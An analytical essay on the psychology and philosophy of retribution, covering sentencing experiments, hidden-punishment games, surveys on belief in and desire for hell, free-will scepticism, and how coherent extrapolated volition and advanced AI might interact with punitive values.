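When asked why they punish, people tend to agree with every respectable reason. It is also hard to infer their reasons from the length of a prison sentence, since prison can serve several purposes at once. Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, instead changed the facts of a case and observed which changes affected the sentence.

Someone who only wants to deter crime should punish more severely when a crime is hard to detect, because a heavier penalty makes up for the smaller chance of getting caught. Carlsmith and colleagues suggest that Britain hanged poor thieves in the eighteenth century for roughly this reason. Someone with this aim should also punish more when newspapers will report the sentence, since more people will hear the warning. A retributivist should ignore both facts, because neither makes the criminal guiltier, and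 consider how much harm the criminal meant to do, and why.

In the first experiment, 336 Princeton students each read about one crime and recommended a punishment. The less blameworthy criminals embezzled money, in one version to help their company's underpaid factory workers overseas. The more blameworthy ones dumped toxic waste for profit, or embezzled to pay for a lavish life and gambling debts. The researchers also varied how hard the crime was to detect, or how much publicity the sentence would get. On a seven-point scale of severity, the average punishment was 4.1 (several months in prison) for the less blameworthy criminals and 5.4 (slightly more than a year) for the others. Difficulty of detection and publicity made no difference.

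The second experiment, with 329 students, tested whether students were overlooking the details about detection. They clearly noticed them, rating the difficult crimes as harder to detect and the publicised ones as more likely to reach the press, but ignored both when setting the punishment. They gave the blameworthy criminal about a year and the less blameworthy one three to four weeks.

Afterwards, 96 of these students read short descriptions of desert and deterrence and sentenced the same criminal again, once from each point of view. Their desert sentences averaged 3.7, almost the same as the 3.8 they had chosen without instructions. Their deterrence sentences were harsher, averaging 4.8, whatever the facts of the case. Carlsmith and colleagues suspect that voters who support laws to deter crime may largely be expressing a wish for more punishment.

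Three other experiments point the same way:

- In *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), the same three researchers varied how likely an offender was to commit similar crimes again. Participants gave longer sentences for more serious offences but took no account of the risk of reoffending.
- Carlsmith (2006), in *The roles of retribution and utility in determining punishment*, let people choose which facts to see. According to Jarrett (2006), in *An eye for an eye…*, 42 students had five chances to pick a category of information before sentencing a criminal. They tended to ask first about things like harm and intent, and felt surer of their sentences once they knew them. Science News' *Why people punish* reports that 97 percent found a fact of this kind the most useful.
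- Carlsmith (2008), in *On Justifying Punishment*, used nationally representative samples instead of students. People supported laws based on deterrence in the abstract, but rejected the consequences of those same laws.

A team in Western Europe later repeated the 2006 experiment online with a more cautious design. The new design changed the results considerably, but retribution remained the most important motive.

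The people in these experiments may still have cared about prevention. In the third study in *Why Do We Punish?*, 351 students rated how much effort a company should put into catching an embezzler and into preventing similar crimes. Their ratings on a seven-point scale averaged 4.2 for catching him and 5.5 for prevention. They may have reasonably thought that better accounting prevents more fraud than a longer sentence does.

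The results also fit both positive and negative retributivism, since someone who treats desert only as a limit would also refuse to add years because a crime was hard to detect. Students who ignored the detection rate might have thought it unfair to punish one embezzler more because others got away. Experiments that change the facts of a case therefore show that people care about desert, but they don't show that people value the suffering.

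It is more telling when people keep supporting a punishment after losing their reason for it. Carlsmith and colleagues cite research on Americans who said they supported the death penalty because it deters murder. When researchers gave them evidence that it does not, their attitudes did not change. This resembles the test of persistence, applied to opinions instead of institutions. But people cling to many opinions despite contrary evidence, so it is hard to know how much of these Americans' support came from a wish for retribution.

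Carlsmith also applied the method to torture. In an article for Nieman Watchdog, he described an experiment in which support for torturing a prisoner depended on the prisoner's past wrongs, not on how likely he was to have useful information. If ordinary people today struggle to separate interrogation from punishment, some of the judges who ordered judicial torture probably did too.

### Punishing someone who will never know

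Economists and psychologists have tried to isolate the wish for retribution using games played for small amounts of real money. In many of these games, players will pay to reduce the earnings of someone who treated them or a stranger unfairly. They may want to teach the cheat a lesson, so in 2014 Molly Crockett, Yagiz Özdemir and Ernst Fehr ran a version in which the person punished would never find out. This hidden punishment cannot deter anybody, but both victims and observers still often paid for it.

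The same researchers asked players about their motives. People who said they wanted to deter cheating did punish more in ways that could deter it. But people who said they wanted retribution were no more likely to pay for hidden punishment. Some people evidently punish for its own sake without recognising or admitting it, which is another reason to distrust what punishers say about their motives.

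Thomas Nadelhoffer and three colleagues had raised the same problem in 2013. They argued that almost all earlier evidence for retributive motives was flawed because the offender could expect to learn about the punishment, so the punisher might only have wanted to send a message. When they removed this possibility, people were still willing to punish.

Young children do it as well. In a study published in 2021, Julia Marshall, Daniel Yudkin and Crockett gave 251 children the chance to stop a badly behaved child from using an iPad, but only by giving up their own turn with it. About a quarter did so even when the other child would never know that it was a punishment, and more did so when the other child would learn the reason. The children seem to have wanted the other child both to suffer and to learn a lesson, and the increase suggests that the lesson mattered to them a great deal.

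Hidden punishment is the closest anyone has come in a laboratory to Kant's island, but it leaves some doubt about whether people want wrongdoers to suffer. People learn to punish in a world where offenders usually find out, and they may carry the habit into a game where it is pointless. Taking money from a cheat also evens up the earnings, and a player could want that without wanting the cheat to suffer. The cheat also loses only a few coins, which is very different from being in pain.

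### Most people have a limit

Nobody in these experiments seems to have wanted unlimited revenge. The Princeton students sentenced an embezzler with a good motive to less than a month and a man who dumped toxic waste to about a year. They went above what they thought the criminal deserved only when told to think about deterrence. Otherwise they limited punishment to what they thought was deserved, as defenders of proportionality would hope.

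*Putting Desert in Its Place* (Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein, 2013) reports seven studies testing a theory by the legal scholar Paul Robinson, who co-wrote the 2002 study, that the law should follow ordinary people's views about deserved punishment. Participants mostly agreed on which traditional crimes were worse than others but agreed only weakly on how severely to punish them. For less serious crimes, they were also willing to depart from the deserved punishment if they thought something else would prevent those crimes. These results make the wish for retribution look more negotiable than Carlsmith's do.

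But embezzlement is a fairly small wrong, so these sentences cannot show how many people would set no upper limit on punishment. To find that out, researchers have to ask about the worst wrongdoers people can imagine, or about hell.

### Who believes in hell?

Slightly more than half of adults in the United States believe in hell. A Pew Research Center survey in 2023–24 found that 55 percent did, compared with 67 percent who believed in heaven. Gallup found that 59 percent believed in hell in 2023, down from 71 percent in 2001. *Eternal outgroups* (Reece, 2023) cites a 2021 Pew survey in which 83 percent of adults believed in some kind of afterlife.

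Belief in hell varies widely between countries. In the World Values Survey, which has asked similar questions around the world since the 1980s, nearly everyone in Egypt and Pakistan believes in hell, compared with about a quarter of people in Britain and small minorities in Sweden and China. The British figure may overstate belief in a traditional hell. According to the European Academy of Religion and Society's *Fire and brimstone*, which discusses research by King's College London, it would be a stretch to assume that the participants meant the hell of Judaism, Christianity or Islam.

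People can believe that hell exists without approving of it or thinking that many people deserve to go there. Earls (2021), writing for the American polling organisation Lifeway Research, reported that 60 percent of Americans under 50 agreed that hell is a real place where certain people will be punished for ever. He also asked whether even the smallest sin deserves everlasting punishment, which is close to Edwards's argument. Among people aged 18 to 34, 29 percent agreed, compared with 32 percent of those aged 35 to 49 and 18 percent of those aged 65 and over. So about half of the younger believers in hell seem to think that only something worse than a small sin deserves it.

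Christianity Today (2021) reported that 38 percent of American Protestants and 16 percent of Catholics thought only their own faith led to eternal life in heaven. In a survey of 353 undergraduates at a Christian-affiliated university, also reported by Christianity Today, only 13 percent thought they were more likely than not to go to hell, and those who imagined a harsher hell were surer of avoiding it.

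Joseph Baker and Alexis Booth found in their 2016 article "Hell to Pay" that Americans who believed more strongly in hell and other supernatural evil were more punitive towards criminals. This doesn't show that this belief made them punitive. People who already want strict punishment may find a punishing God more plausible, as some of the law-and-order experiments by Jackson and colleagues suggest.

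A person could also welcome belief in hell because it might deter crime, without wanting anybody to burn. Azim Shariff and Mijke Rhemtulla compared crime rates with surveys of 143,197 people in 67 countries and reported in 2012 that crime was lower where more people believed in hell, and higher where more believed in heaven. But countries differ in their police, their wealth and how fully they record crimes, and a comparison between countries cannot show whether the believers themselves behave better. Shariff and Lara Aknin later found, as reported in *Going through hell* (Dolan, 2014), that people who believe in hell tend to be less happy and less satisfied with their lives.

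### Would people create a hell if there were none?

A group of researchers worried about fanatical ideologies surveyed 3,082 adults online to find out how many people would want others to suffer endlessly, and published the results in 2026. They recruited people in the United States, which is mostly Christian; in Britain and China, where most people are atheist or agnostic; and in Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, which are mostly Muslim. They kept only the answers of the 1,084 people who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, gave a plausible age and did not badly contradict themselves on one pair of questions.

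The survey asked people to rate their agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The first was that if hell did not exist, or stopped existing, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering for ever. The second was that the world should have a system that makes people who deserve it feel unbearable pain for ever. The third was that the respondent would create such a system if they could.

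Two other questions tested whether people meant it. One asked how long the most evil people should experience extreme, unbearable pain, with eleven possible answers, from "not at all" through minutes and hours to "millions of years" and "forever". The other asked what proportion of the world's people deserve unbearable pain forever, answered on a slider from 0 to 100 percent.

The researchers called an answer "consistent and concerning" if the person chose 5 or more for a statement, chose "forever", and put the deserving at 1 percent of humanity or more, which is over 80 million people.

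| Statement | Agreed, US and UK | Agreed, China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey | Consistent and concerning, US, UK and Pakistan | Consistent and concerning, China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if there were none | 18–20% | 51–57% | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 13–18% | 39–53% | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 15% | 35–52% | 7–11% | 16–23% |

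Pakistan moves from one group to the other because its answers were the least consistent. Of its respondents, 51 percent agreed that we should create a hell where suffering lasts "forever", but about half of them chose a shorter period when asked directly how long the worst people should suffer. Only 25 percent supported such a hell and also chose "forever", and only 10.5 percent met all three conditions.

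The last condition excludes people who want endless torment for only a very few. Someone who would send a few dictators to hell forever, but put the share of people who deserve it at 0 percent, would not count as "consistent and concerning". The answers on duration are a better guide to how many people would make suffering endless for anyone at all. In the American and British samples, 18 to 19 percent chose "forever" for the most evil people, as did 32 to 43 percent in the other four countries.

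Most people in every country therefore chose something short of forever, which agrees with the experiments on sentencing. But a limited punishment is not always proportionate, since "millions of years" is also short of forever.

Belief in hell does not explain well why the wish for endless punishment is more common in some countries than in others. Few people in China believe in hell, yet a larger share of the Chinese sample consistently wanted to create one than in the United States, where most people believe in it. Some religious believers may have rejected creating a hell because they think only God has the right to judge. The wish for endless punishment does not seem to require religion.

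### Were the people who agreed sadists?

Agreeing that we should create hell correlated with sadism at 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The eight-item sadism questionnaire does not mention anyone deserving to suffer, so the link is not a product of similar wording. Correlations with items about fanaticism were somewhat higher, at 0.26 to 0.37, and the strongest was with the belief that society should always follow one's own core principles whether or not other people agree. Seeing other people as less than human correlated with agreement at 0.21.

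These relationships are modest. A correlation of 0.25 means that differences in sadism account for about 6 percent of the differences in how people ranked on the hell question. The correlation may also be partly an artefact, because some people tend to agree with any questionnaire statement and would score higher on both measures.

The survey's statements covered only the suffering of "evil" or "deserving" people, so both of the types Aquinas distinguished, the cruel and the savage, could have agreed with them. Agreement was only weakly linked to sadism, which suggests that many who agreed were not savage in his sense.

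### How far can the answers be trusted?

The researchers excluded almost two-thirds of their respondents, and in Pakistan they kept only 13 percent. This suggests that some of the people who remained may also have been careless, since someone can pass two attention checks and still rush through the rest. A reader raised this concern about China, where respondents seemed less careful than those in the United States and Britain, and suggested using response times to estimate how many had been careless. One of the researchers replied that they had not recorded the time spent on each question. She added that they had designed the "consistent and concerning" measure so that random answers would rarely meet it, and that the result held even when they removed every attention check.

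Her first point is easy to verify. A person clicking at random has three chances in seven of agreeing with a statement and one in eleven of choosing "forever", and nearly always puts the slider at 1 percent or more:

3/7 × 1/11 × 100/101 ≈ 0.039

About 4 percent of random clickers would count as consistent and concerning. This is well below the result in every country, so random clicking would make the measured figure lower than the true one. If three in ten of the Chinese respondents whom the researchers kept had clicked at random, a result of 19 percent would imply that about 25 percent of the careful ones met the test.

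Carelessness that follows a pattern is a worse problem. "Forever" was the last option, so somebody who agreed with everything and always chose the last answer would count as wanting endless suffering. The researchers caught some of these people by asking, on an earlier page, what proportion of humanity deserves an extremely happy life. They dropped anyone whose two proportions added up to more than 110 percent, which removes people who pushed both sliders to the right. Someone who agreed with everything but moved the sliders more carelessly could still get through.

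The answers about the proportion of humanity are much weaker evidence than the main result. More than half of the respondents said that at least 1 percent of people deserve unbearable pain for ever, and a quarter said at least 7 percent. Someone clicking at random would answer 7 percent or more about 93 times in 100, so if 15 percent of the remaining respondents had clicked at random, they would account for 14 of those 25 percentage points. If the slider moved in whole percentages, 1 percent was also the lowest answer above zero, even for someone thinking of only a handful of tyrants.

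A supplementary table briefly made the results look far worse because it covered 2,980 people, including nearly everyone the researchers later excluded. In that table, a quarter of Chinese respondents appeared to think at least 58 percent of humanity deserved eternal pain, which one reader said was so crazy that there must be another explanation. In the filtered sample, a quarter of Chinese respondents said 10 percent or more.

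That filtered table covered 1,036 people rather than 1,084. One of the researchers explained that the team had replaced earlier wordings of the hell and duration questions partway through the survey, so fewer people answered the final versions. Changing the wording during a survey isn't ideal, but it affected under 5 percent of the sample.

The figures for China also differ slightly between the main results and an earlier comment by one of the researchers, who gave 16 to 19 percent for China and 10 to 14 percent for the United States. The two sources are consistent if he was giving each country's range across the three statements. China would then be lowest in its group on each statement, and Turkey and Saudi Arabia would have the highest figures.

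Differences this small mean little. If the 1,084 people were spread evenly, each country would have about 180, and a result of 20 percent would have a margin of error of about six points. The gap between 11 and 14 percent is well within that margin, and the gap between the two groups of countries is only somewhat more reliable.

The samples do not represent national populations either. The respondents came from companies that pay people to take surveys, and the answers varied by company. In the American sample from Prolific, 39 percent were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14 percent in the one from Positly, which is closer to the national figure. The researchers used professional translators, but words such as "evil" and "deserve" may still be stronger or weaker in Chinese, Turkish, Urdu and Arabic. The answers were similar but somewhat less retributive among the 748 people who reported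 being fluent in the survey's language, never contradicted themselves about the proportions and wrote thoughtful comments.

The wording of the questions causes the most doubt. The researchers admit that people reading quickly may have treated the first statement as a chance to express disapproval of evil people. The second and third statements refer to "deserving people", which assumes that some people deserve unbearable pain forever. Respondents who accepted that premise only while reading the statement might agree with it, and the "forever" question would identify some of them but not all.

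Some may also have wanted hell as a warning. Someone who believes that fear of hell keeps people honest could want to create it if it disappeared, but would have no reason to if nobody living could hear about it. The survey does not separate these people from those who value the suffering itself. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr separated the two motives by letting players punish in secret. A better question would describe a hell that nobody on earth would learn about and ask people what they would give up to build it.

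The largest difference between this survey and the experiments with money or iPads is that nobody had to give up anything to agree. Agreeing with a sentence about hell takes a second and harms nobody. Some of the people who consistently agreed would presumably not agree if they had to watch one person suffer for an afternoon. A reader suggested testing how firmly they held their views by having a chatbot interview them and gently argue for less suffering.

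## Would the wish for retribution survive better information and longer reflection?

In the past, much of the wish to make people suffer depended on false beliefs, and it would probably have faded if people had known more. The wish to give a murderer some limited punishment is more likely to last, since philosophers who have studied the arguments for decades still disagree about it. Endless torment has much weaker support, but some people believe in it so firmly that evidence may not change their minds.

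### What people would want if they knew more

Idealization means asking what people would want if they were better informed and had reflected more. Someone who orders mushroom soup would send it back if she knew the mushrooms were poisonous, so in one sense she never wanted it. In 2004 the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an advanced AI should act on humanity's idealized wishes, which he called its coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and act where those predicted wishes agreed.

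Yudkowsky expected even one person's wishes to be hard to predict. He used "spread" to mean that chance events could lead the same person to different conclusions, and "muddle" to mean self-contradiction, such as wanting a banana only until you have it.

Better information would have removed many of the past reasons for cruelty. The villagers who petitioned for witch trials after a hailstorm wanted to save their crops, and would have had no reason to burn anyone if they had known what causes hail. But people can learn that the accused are innocent without changing their minds about what the guilty deserve. A Bamberg judge who learned that nobody had ever met the Devil would have had to release Johannes Junius, but might still have thought that a real devil-worshipper should burn.

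People can also be wrong about how punishing will make them feel. In an experiment published in 2008, Carlsmith, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert let some players punish a cheat in a money game. People expected punishing to make them feel better, but the punishers felt worse afterwards than players who never had the chance, apparently because they kept thinking about the cheat. Knowing this might put off someone who wants to punish in order to feel better, but not someone who thinks the cheat deserves to be punished.

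### Does evolution explain the intuition away?

Retributivists rely heavily on intuitions about cases, such as the feeling that a murderer should suffer even if nobody benefits. An evolutionary debunking argument is meant to undermine an intuition by explaining why evolution would have led people to have it whether or not it was true. The philosophers Joshua Greene and Peter Singer used this kind of argument to defend consequentialism. Critics answered that it would also undermine consequentialism, because evolution also explains why people think pain is bad, and consequentialists need that belief.

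Wiegman (2017), in *The Evolution of Retribution*, tries to avoid this problem with a narrower argument:

1. Anger makes people want to punish someone because of what he did, not because of what the punishment will achieve.
2. Anger evolved to work this way because of its results. People who punished cheats even at a loss to themselves made others cooperate.
3. People would therefore feel that punishment has value apart from its results, whether or not it has any.
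4. So the feeling is not evidence that punishment has such value.

He illustrates the first two steps with an experiment that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002. In groups of four, each player received 20 units of money and could put any amount into a shared project, which paid every member 0.4 units for each unit contributed. If three players put in everything and the fourth nothing, the free rider finished with 44 units and the others with 24. By the sixth round, 58.9 percent of players were contributing nothing.

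In another version of the game, players could pay one unit to take three from somebody else. By the sixth round, 38.9 percent were contributing everything. Players knew they would never meet the same person twice, yet more than 80 percent punished someone at least once, and they punished just as often in the last round, when nobody could gain from it later. They said they would feel angrier at a free rider the less he had given. Wiegman calls this only "a pinch of evidence" for his evolutionary story, which must be true for the argument to apply to real people.

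Wiegman explains the last two steps with a story about Geppetto, who is building a cyborg boy called Pinocchio. Geppetto expects bullies to pick on the boy, so he programmes him with an urge to fight back, which will make them leave him alone in the long run. Pinocchio comes to feel that resisting bullies is right whatever the consequences. If he learned why Geppetto had given him the urge, he should stop trusting that feeling, although he might still be wise to act on it. Similarly, Wiegman allows that societies might do well to punish people according to what they deserve, provided they do it for the good results.

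He answers the charge that his argument proves too much by arguing that deterrence is, by definition, independent of any value that doesn't depend on consequences. So an intuition that evolved to deter cheats could be right about what people deserve only by coincidence. Survival and moral good are not independent in this way, since staying alive may be part of living well.

This answer is only partly convincing. The belief that pain is bad in itself is also about value apart from consequences, and people presumably evolved it because avoiding pain helped them avoid injury. Wiegman could say that this belief concerns a state and not an action, but it is hard to see why that should make its origin less troubling.

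Even a sound debunking argument might not remove the wish for retribution. Parents who learn why natural selection favoured love for children still love theirs. The argument should trouble someone who punishes because he believes suffering can be objectively deserved, but it is less of a problem for someone who simply wants murderers to suffer and doesn't claim that they objectively deserve it.

### Would people stop blaming if they gave up free will?

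Scepticism about free will is a more direct threat, because if nobody is responsible in the way desert requires, nobody deserves to suffer. Derk Pereboom imagines a man called Plum who kills someone for selfish reasons while neuroscientists control his brain from moment to moment. Most people would not blame Plum. In later versions of the case, the neuroscientists only programme Plum at the start of his life, then a strict upbringing shapes him instead, and finally he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens. Pereboom sees no step in this series at which Plum could become blameworthy. Gregg Caruso adds that people's characters and circumstances are largely a matter of luck.

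The usual reply comes from compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine what they do. Some of them say Plum is to blame even in the first case, provided he acted for reasons he accepted as his own. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 59 percent leaned towards compatibilism and about 11 percent towards the view that there is no free will. So most of the philosophers surveyed still think people can be responsible, though a compatibilist need not be a retributivist.

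Psychologists have also tested whether doubts about free will make people less punitive. In 2014 Azim Shariff and seven colleagues reported that people who believed less in free will were less retributive but no less interested in preventing crime. Students who read a passage against free will recommended shorter prison sentences than other students did, and learning about the brain had a similar effect.

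Later studies cast doubt on whether weakening belief in free will reduces punishment. In 2021 Oliver Genschow and colleagues gave 87 professional judges texts arguing against free will. The judges' belief in free will fell, but their recommended sentences stayed the same. Genschow's team then combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. The texts did weaken belief in free will, but after correcting for small samples and publication bias, the team found no good evidence that this changed anything else.

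These experiments provide little evidence about long reflection, because reading a short text is very different from years of thought. Pereboom and Caruso are better examples of people who became convinced that we lack the responsibility retribution requires, and they gave up the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Dahan Katz, who defends retributive punishment, agrees in *The Dogma of Opposing Welfare and Retribution* (2023) that an absence of responsibility would be a reason to reject it.

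### Reasons to expect it to last

Moore thinks that reflection supports retributivism. He treats judgements about particular cases as evidence for a general principle, much as people conclude that emeralds are green after seeing many green ones. One of his examples, which Wiegman quotes in *The Evolution of Retribution: Theological Implications*, comes from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A nobleman sets his dogs on a young boy, and they tear him apart in front of his mother. Moore asks readers to suppose that punishing the man would do no one any good. Most readers still want him punished, and in the novel even the gentle Alyosha says that he should be shot.

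Nietzsche would have said that such judgements come from resentment. In reply, Moore asks readers to imagine being the nobleman. They would feel guilty and think they deserved to suffer, he argues, and people do not resent themselves in the way Nietzsche described. This is a fair answer to Nietzsche, but guilt probably has an evolutionary history too, and a guilty person may want to make amends more than to be hurt.

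Dahan Katz's argument implies that kinder people would not necessarily give up punishment. She is replying to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who thinks that anger includes the idea that it would be good for the wrongdoer to suffer, and wants societies to concentrate on preventing harm instead. Dahan Katz answers that societies can both prevent harm and punish. A university should teach its students about sexual assault whether or not one has just occurred, but if that is its only response after an assault, it ignores what happened to the victim. She thinks that respect for the equal worth of every person gives us a reason to help people before a crime and a reason to hold the offender to account after it.

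Dahan Katz also disputes the claim that retributive ideas produce cruel prisons. American sentencing gives great weight to how dangerous an offender seems, while German law follows principles of culpability more closely and is much milder. The two countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle the matter, but it fits the point that desert can limit punishment. Her view also differs from the gaoler's wish to see a smuggler shiver, because she thinks retributivists need not regard suffering as good. A person who reflected as she does might therefore keep punishment but lose any pleasure in it.

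Theologians seem to offer better evidence that even the wish for endless torment can last, but this evidence is limited because they did not treat all their beliefs as open to revision. Augustine, Aquinas and Edwards were highly intelligent, spent much of their lives thinking about sin and punishment, and still endorsed hell, so learning and careful thought do not reliably get rid of the belief. However, they took particular texts to be the word of God, and Aquinas and Edwards inherited a long tradition of reading those texts in one way. Others who studied the same scriptures, such as Gregory of Nyssa, came to the opposite conclusion. We cannot tell from these examples what Edwards would have wanted if he had become convinced that human beings invented hell.

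### Limited punishment and endless torment

A person could reject endless torment after reflection and still support ordinary punishment. In an essay on hell, Wiegman explains that someone who no longer trusted her feelings about desert would still have practical reasons for prison, such as deterrence and public safety, but that none of these justifies a punishment without end. Someone who gave up the idea that suffering is good apart from its results would therefore have no reason left to want hell.

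A person who wants endless torment must also think that guilt can be unlimited, or that punishment need not match guilt. Believers usually rely on claims about God and scripture too. An argument or discovery could undermine any of these beliefs. The annihilationists rejected endless pain but kept a limited retribution.

But the Chinese answers to the six-country survey suggest that the wish does not always depend on religious belief. People who never believed in God would not change their minds on learning that there is none. They might if they learned what the suffering would be like, but nobody has tested this.

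### Would a cruel ruler reflect his way to kindness?

In April 2026 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, started a dispute about how a bad person's values would turn out if that person became better informed and wiser. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, imagines that the Russian president has everything he wants, is in no danger of losing power, and can learn any fact and make himself wiser. Habryka thinks the result would probably be a world full of flourishing people, much better than an empty universe.

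Habryka's main argument is that most of a dictator's cruelty is instrumental. A ruler who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy them off and crush his rivals whether he enjoys it or not, and a ruler who was perfectly secure could stop. He adds that Putin has friends, people he loves and an ordinary sense of beauty. Habryka accepts that Putin might want to torture his enemies for ever, but expects him to stop at the enemies he already has. Someone who hates a man called Bob might torment him, but would need a very unusual outlook to want trillions of copies of Bob to torment as well. Habryka put the chance that Putin values torture for its own sake at about 3 percent.

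Thane Ruthenis, commenting on the essay, argued that many people enjoy terrorising others as well as being admired. He also thought a believer's wish for a hell could have become a terminal value, "a picture of what a 'just' world looks like", and could therefore survive the loss of belief in God. He considered an all-powerful Putin worse than human extinction. Another reader described hatred as a compulsion. In this account, someone who hates Bob is furious that Bob isn't suffering more, however much he already suffers, and might deliberately reflect in a way that protects the hatred, because giving it up would let Bob off.

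Habryka replied that people would recognise such a compulsion as a malfunction and not endorse it. Many would, but the judge who wanted the smuggler to serve his last three months was calm and felt no compulsion. The essay makes a stronger case that reflection would calm a vengeful ruler than that it would change a sincere retributivist's mind.

Several readers doubted that Putin would reflect at all, because he could use an AI to become cleverer and live longer without questioning his values. Habryka answered that a man with centuries ahead of him would be unlikely to refuse to become wiser, but he accepted that most worlds in which Putin gained such power would go worse than the one in his essay.

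In May another contributor to LessWrong argued that the outcome could depend on the order of events. If Hitler learned economics, sociology and psychology first, he would discover that Jews had not caused the problems he blamed on them. If he gained the power to edit his own mind first, he might make his hatred permanent for fear of losing it. One reader objected that CEV should consider every possible order. Yudkowsky's idea of spread is meant to do that, but it doesn't specify how much weight the hateful outcomes should get.

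The contributor guessed that between 5 and 50 percent of people would still value other people's suffering after reflection. Other readers guessed under 5 percent, or about 1 percent. When a reader asked whether these guesses covered anyone who values justice for its own sake, the contributor said that hurting people in proportion to the harm they had done seemed fair, but torturing unbelievers forever did not. Much of the gap between the guesses may come from people drawing this line in different places.

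The researchers who ran the six-country survey are also pessimistic. They note that Yudkowsky's formula is based on what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were, and a fanatic may wish to be more devout and less willing to compromise. When the world conflicts with their beliefs, some fanatics change the world to match. The researchers give the example of Yigal Amir, who murdered the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, partly, it seems, to make biblical predictions come true.

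Many people who are not fanatics also say they would put faith before evidence. In the World Values Survey, 30 percent of Americans said they would keep their religious beliefs if science contradicted them. This is weaker evidence than it looks that their beliefs would survive better information, because respondents may expect science to be wrong in such a conflict, whereas idealization assumes that they know the truth.

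A zealot who doesn't want to know more is a hard case. If the AI respects his wish to stay ignorant, he may go on wanting others to be damned. If it teaches him anyway, the result may be the wish of a different kind of person, and he would say it is no longer his.

### What if a few people still wanted hell?

CEV is supposed to combine everyone's idealized wishes, and some ways of combining them would give a cruel minority enormous influence. Thomas Cederborg showed this for a version in which every person has a delegate in an imaginary parliament that negotiates over what the AI should do (Cederborg (2023), *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*). The delegates must bargain as if someone will draw one vote at random and obey it, although nobody will. Without this rule, a narrow majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

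Suppose that 99 percent of people would create a heaven for everybody, which is worth 1 to each of them, and that an empty future is worth 0. The other 1 percent would create a hell for everyone but themselves, which is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For a member of the majority, the imaginary lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

This is worse than an empty future, so the majority's delegates would accept almost any bargain that stopped the fanatics from voting for hell, even one that gave the fanatics the whole future and everyone else nothing. Yudkowsky used the same figures when he accepted Cederborg's objection and agreed that nobody should build an AI that starts from such a lottery.

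More generally, if a share *f* of people want hell, the lottery is worse than nothing when hell is more than (1 − *f*) ÷ *f* times as bad as heaven is good. If one person in a thousand wants hell, the threshold is 999 times. If 11 percent of people still wanted a hell after reflection, which is the low end of what the six-country survey found before any reflection, the threshold would be about eight times.

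In Cederborg's example, the majority agrees to be tormented. The fanatics threaten everyone else with the worst punishment an AI can invent, and offer a lesser one if the others vote for it. Under the lesser punishment, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each non-fanatic to care about and torments those minds for 10¹⁵ years. If 1 percent of people are fanatics, the others would accept this only if the full punishment were more than about 100 times as bad as the lesser one. With hell fixed at 100, as in the calculation above, they would give up heaven but would not agree to any serious suffering.

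A reader argued similarly in the discussion of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone, the two punishments are almost equally bad and the threat fails. Cederborg replied that the lesser punishment includes only horrors its victims can understand, so a clever AI could always find something far worse. But a horror beyond anyone's understanding might not frighten people 100 times as much.

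His other example, which does not need extreme numbers, is a man called Steve who wants everyone else punished but will settle for extra resources. The more hateful Steve is, the more the others will give him, so the system rewards hatred.

Some defenders of CEV think future minds could be designed to feel joy as intensely as agony. If hell were only as bad as heaven is good, the lottery would be worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and a 1 percent minority would have little to bargain with. Joy might match agony in newly designed minds, but people living now can probably suffer much more intensely than they can feel joy.

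The reader who thought the threat would fail also proposed that nobody should have to be part of an outcome they haven't consented to, and that people could have themselves deleted from the fanatics' memories. Cederborg answered that the fanatics want every heretic punished on principle, whether or not they remember any in particular. This reply defeats the deletion proposal but is weaker against the consent rule, which would also protect newly created victims if the AI enforced it.

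Cederborg's own solution is for the AI to ignore a preference about a person unless it shows concern for her well-being or she approves of the AI counting it. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), he argues that the problem is inherent in any AI that does what a group wants. That depends partly on definitions, since a group can want rules that protect its members from one another, as countries do when they adopt a bill of rights.

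His rule would protect heretics from fanatics, but it would also rule out much milder retribution. If a victim's family asked for the murderer to serve ten years because he deserved it, the AI would have to ignore them unless the murderer approved.

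## What could punitive values do in the hands of far more powerful agents?

Punitive values could lead far more powerful agents to cause suffering on a scale that no past state could reach, because the limits on punishment have mostly been practical. Victims died, prisons cost money, and someone had to carry out the punishment. Advanced AI might remove those limits and leave only the punisher's own sense of when to stop. Most people who want wrongdoers to suffer have such a sense, but no one can confidently estimate how likely it is that someone who lacks it will gain that much power.

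### What has limited punishment so far

| Limit | How it worked in the past | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's death | Damiens died the same day, and even a life sentence ends | Medicine that prolongs life, or simulated minds that an operator can restore |
| The punisher's death or defeat | The Bamberg witch hunt subsided after its chief promoter died | Rulers who live much longer, or an AI that keeps following their orders |
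| Cost | Prisons need guards, food and buildings | Automated guards and cheap computing |
| Reluctant helpers | Shopkeepers refused to sell materials for Damiens's execution | Machines that obey |
| Mercy | About four in five people condemned to death in England and Wales between 1770 and 1830 escaped hanging | Nothing technical |
| Proportionality | Courts kept the worst deaths for what they saw as the worst crimes | Nothing technical, but a belief in unlimited guilt removes it |

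Death was the firmest of these limits, because harsher torture usually killed the victim sooner. Writers on hell got around this by imagining victims whose bodies are restored. Something similar would be possible with a simulated mind, meaning a computer program detailed enough to think and feel as a person does. Its operator could save a copy and restore it after each injury. If the program ran a thousand times faster than a brain, the simulated person would live through a thousand years of torment in one calendar year.

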